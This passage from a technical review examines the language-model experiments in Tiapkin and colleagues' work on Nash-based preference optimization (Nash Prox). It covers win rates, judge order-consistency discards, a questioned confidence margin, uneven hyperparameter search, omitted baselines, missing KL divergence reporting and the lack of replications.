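For the revision, Tiapkin and colleagues switched to Gemma-3-4B and trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. They used about 80,200 training prompts in batches of 32, for about 2,505 updates. The preference model again had 2 billion parameters. The new judge was Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model that they prompted to decide which response followed the instructions better. It was more independent than the earlier judge because they did not train it on the preference model's data.

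Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the starting model, 53.4% against Online DPO and 56.3% against Online IPO. The judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, and Tiapkin and colleagues discarded the pair if the verdict changed with the order, which happened in about 40% of comparisons. Counting the discarded pairs as ties would shrink these leads. At a 40% discard rate, the 53.4% against Online DPO would become about 52%.

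The paper gives a margin of ±1.7 points for that result, at 99.9% confidence. By its formula, a margin this small requires about 13,000 consistent verdicts, but the paper describes only about 4,220 held-out prompts. One comparison per prompt, with 40% discarded, would leave about 2,500 verdicts and a margin of ±3.9 points. The lead over Online DPO would then be significant at the usual 95% level but not at 99.9%, while the lead over Online IPO would still be significant at both. The evaluation may have used several responses per prompt, which would explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't mention this.

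Nash Prox again had the advantage of a larger search, with 27 combinations of settings compared with nine for each baseline. The selected penalties also follow the earlier pattern. Nash Prox used 0.001 towards the reference and 0.01 towards the target policy, while both baselines used 0.01 towards the reference.

Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO, estimating that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours. A Nash Prox run took roughly 33 GPU-hours (about 11 hours on two A100s, plus a third GPU for the preference model). They attribute Nash-MD's heavy compute use to sampling from the mixture, and EGPO's to a reference implementation that repeatedly unloads and reloads the optimizer. The EGPO estimate therefore reflects its current code at least as much as the algorithm. Without these two methods, Online IPO is the only baseline designed to find the game's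 equilibrium.

Online DPO, which diverged in the synthetic game, was the strongest baseline here. One likely reason is that the judge's preferences contained far fewer cycles than the synthetic ones. In both language-model experiments, the average win rates ranked the trained models consistently from best to worst, with no cycles. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, looked for cycles among individual responses, using summaries written by language models and a different pairwise judge, PairRM. Only 1.4% of response triples formed a cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit missed PairRM's win probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average. If the Gemma judges behave similarly, the language-model experiments here hardly test the cyclic preferences that motivate the game.

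### Exploitability and distance from the reference

Neither version reports an exploitability gap for a language model. Calculating one exactly is infeasible with so many possible responses, but training a new model to beat the finished one would give a lower bound. The published win rates are a similar test against a handful of opponents, none of which beat NashMP or Nash Prox, but those opponents were not trained to beat them.

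The language-model results also omit the KL divergence from the reference, although it would have been easy to estimate. The training loss already computes the log-probability of each response under both the model and the reference, so averaging the difference over the model's own responses would give an estimate.

Without the policies' KL divergences from the reference, we cannot tell which method did better in the regularized game, where each unit of divergence lowers a policy's payoff by β. At Nash Prox's β of 0.001, its 3.4-point lead over Online DPO would disappear if its divergence were about 34 units larger than Online DPO's, or 0.13 per token over a 256-token response. Such a difference is possible because Nash Prox was penalized much less than Online DPO for moving away from the reference. The 2025 result is less sensitive to divergence because β was ten times smaller, so NashMP's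 lead over Online IPO would disappear only at a difference of about 290 units.

### Replications and code

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated either language-model experiment. Later work on the same game uses other baselines or discusses only the theory. Ahmed and colleagues compare their method only with Nash-MD in their main experiments. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) lists Nash-MD, IPO-MD, MPO and EGPO as the existing algorithms for comparison, but not NashMP. Koriyama and Liang discuss NashMP's convergence guarantee but not its experiments.

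Tiapkin and colleagues appear not to have released their code, and their 2025 poster doesn't link to any. Both versions of the paper use TRL, an open-source training library, with public Gemma checkpoints and RLHFlow datasets. The appendices list learning rates, batch sizes and penalties, and the 2025 version includes pseudocode for the training loop, so another group could rebuild the main runs. Each Nash Prox run takes about 33 GPU-hours, so repeating it with several seeds would take fairly little compute.
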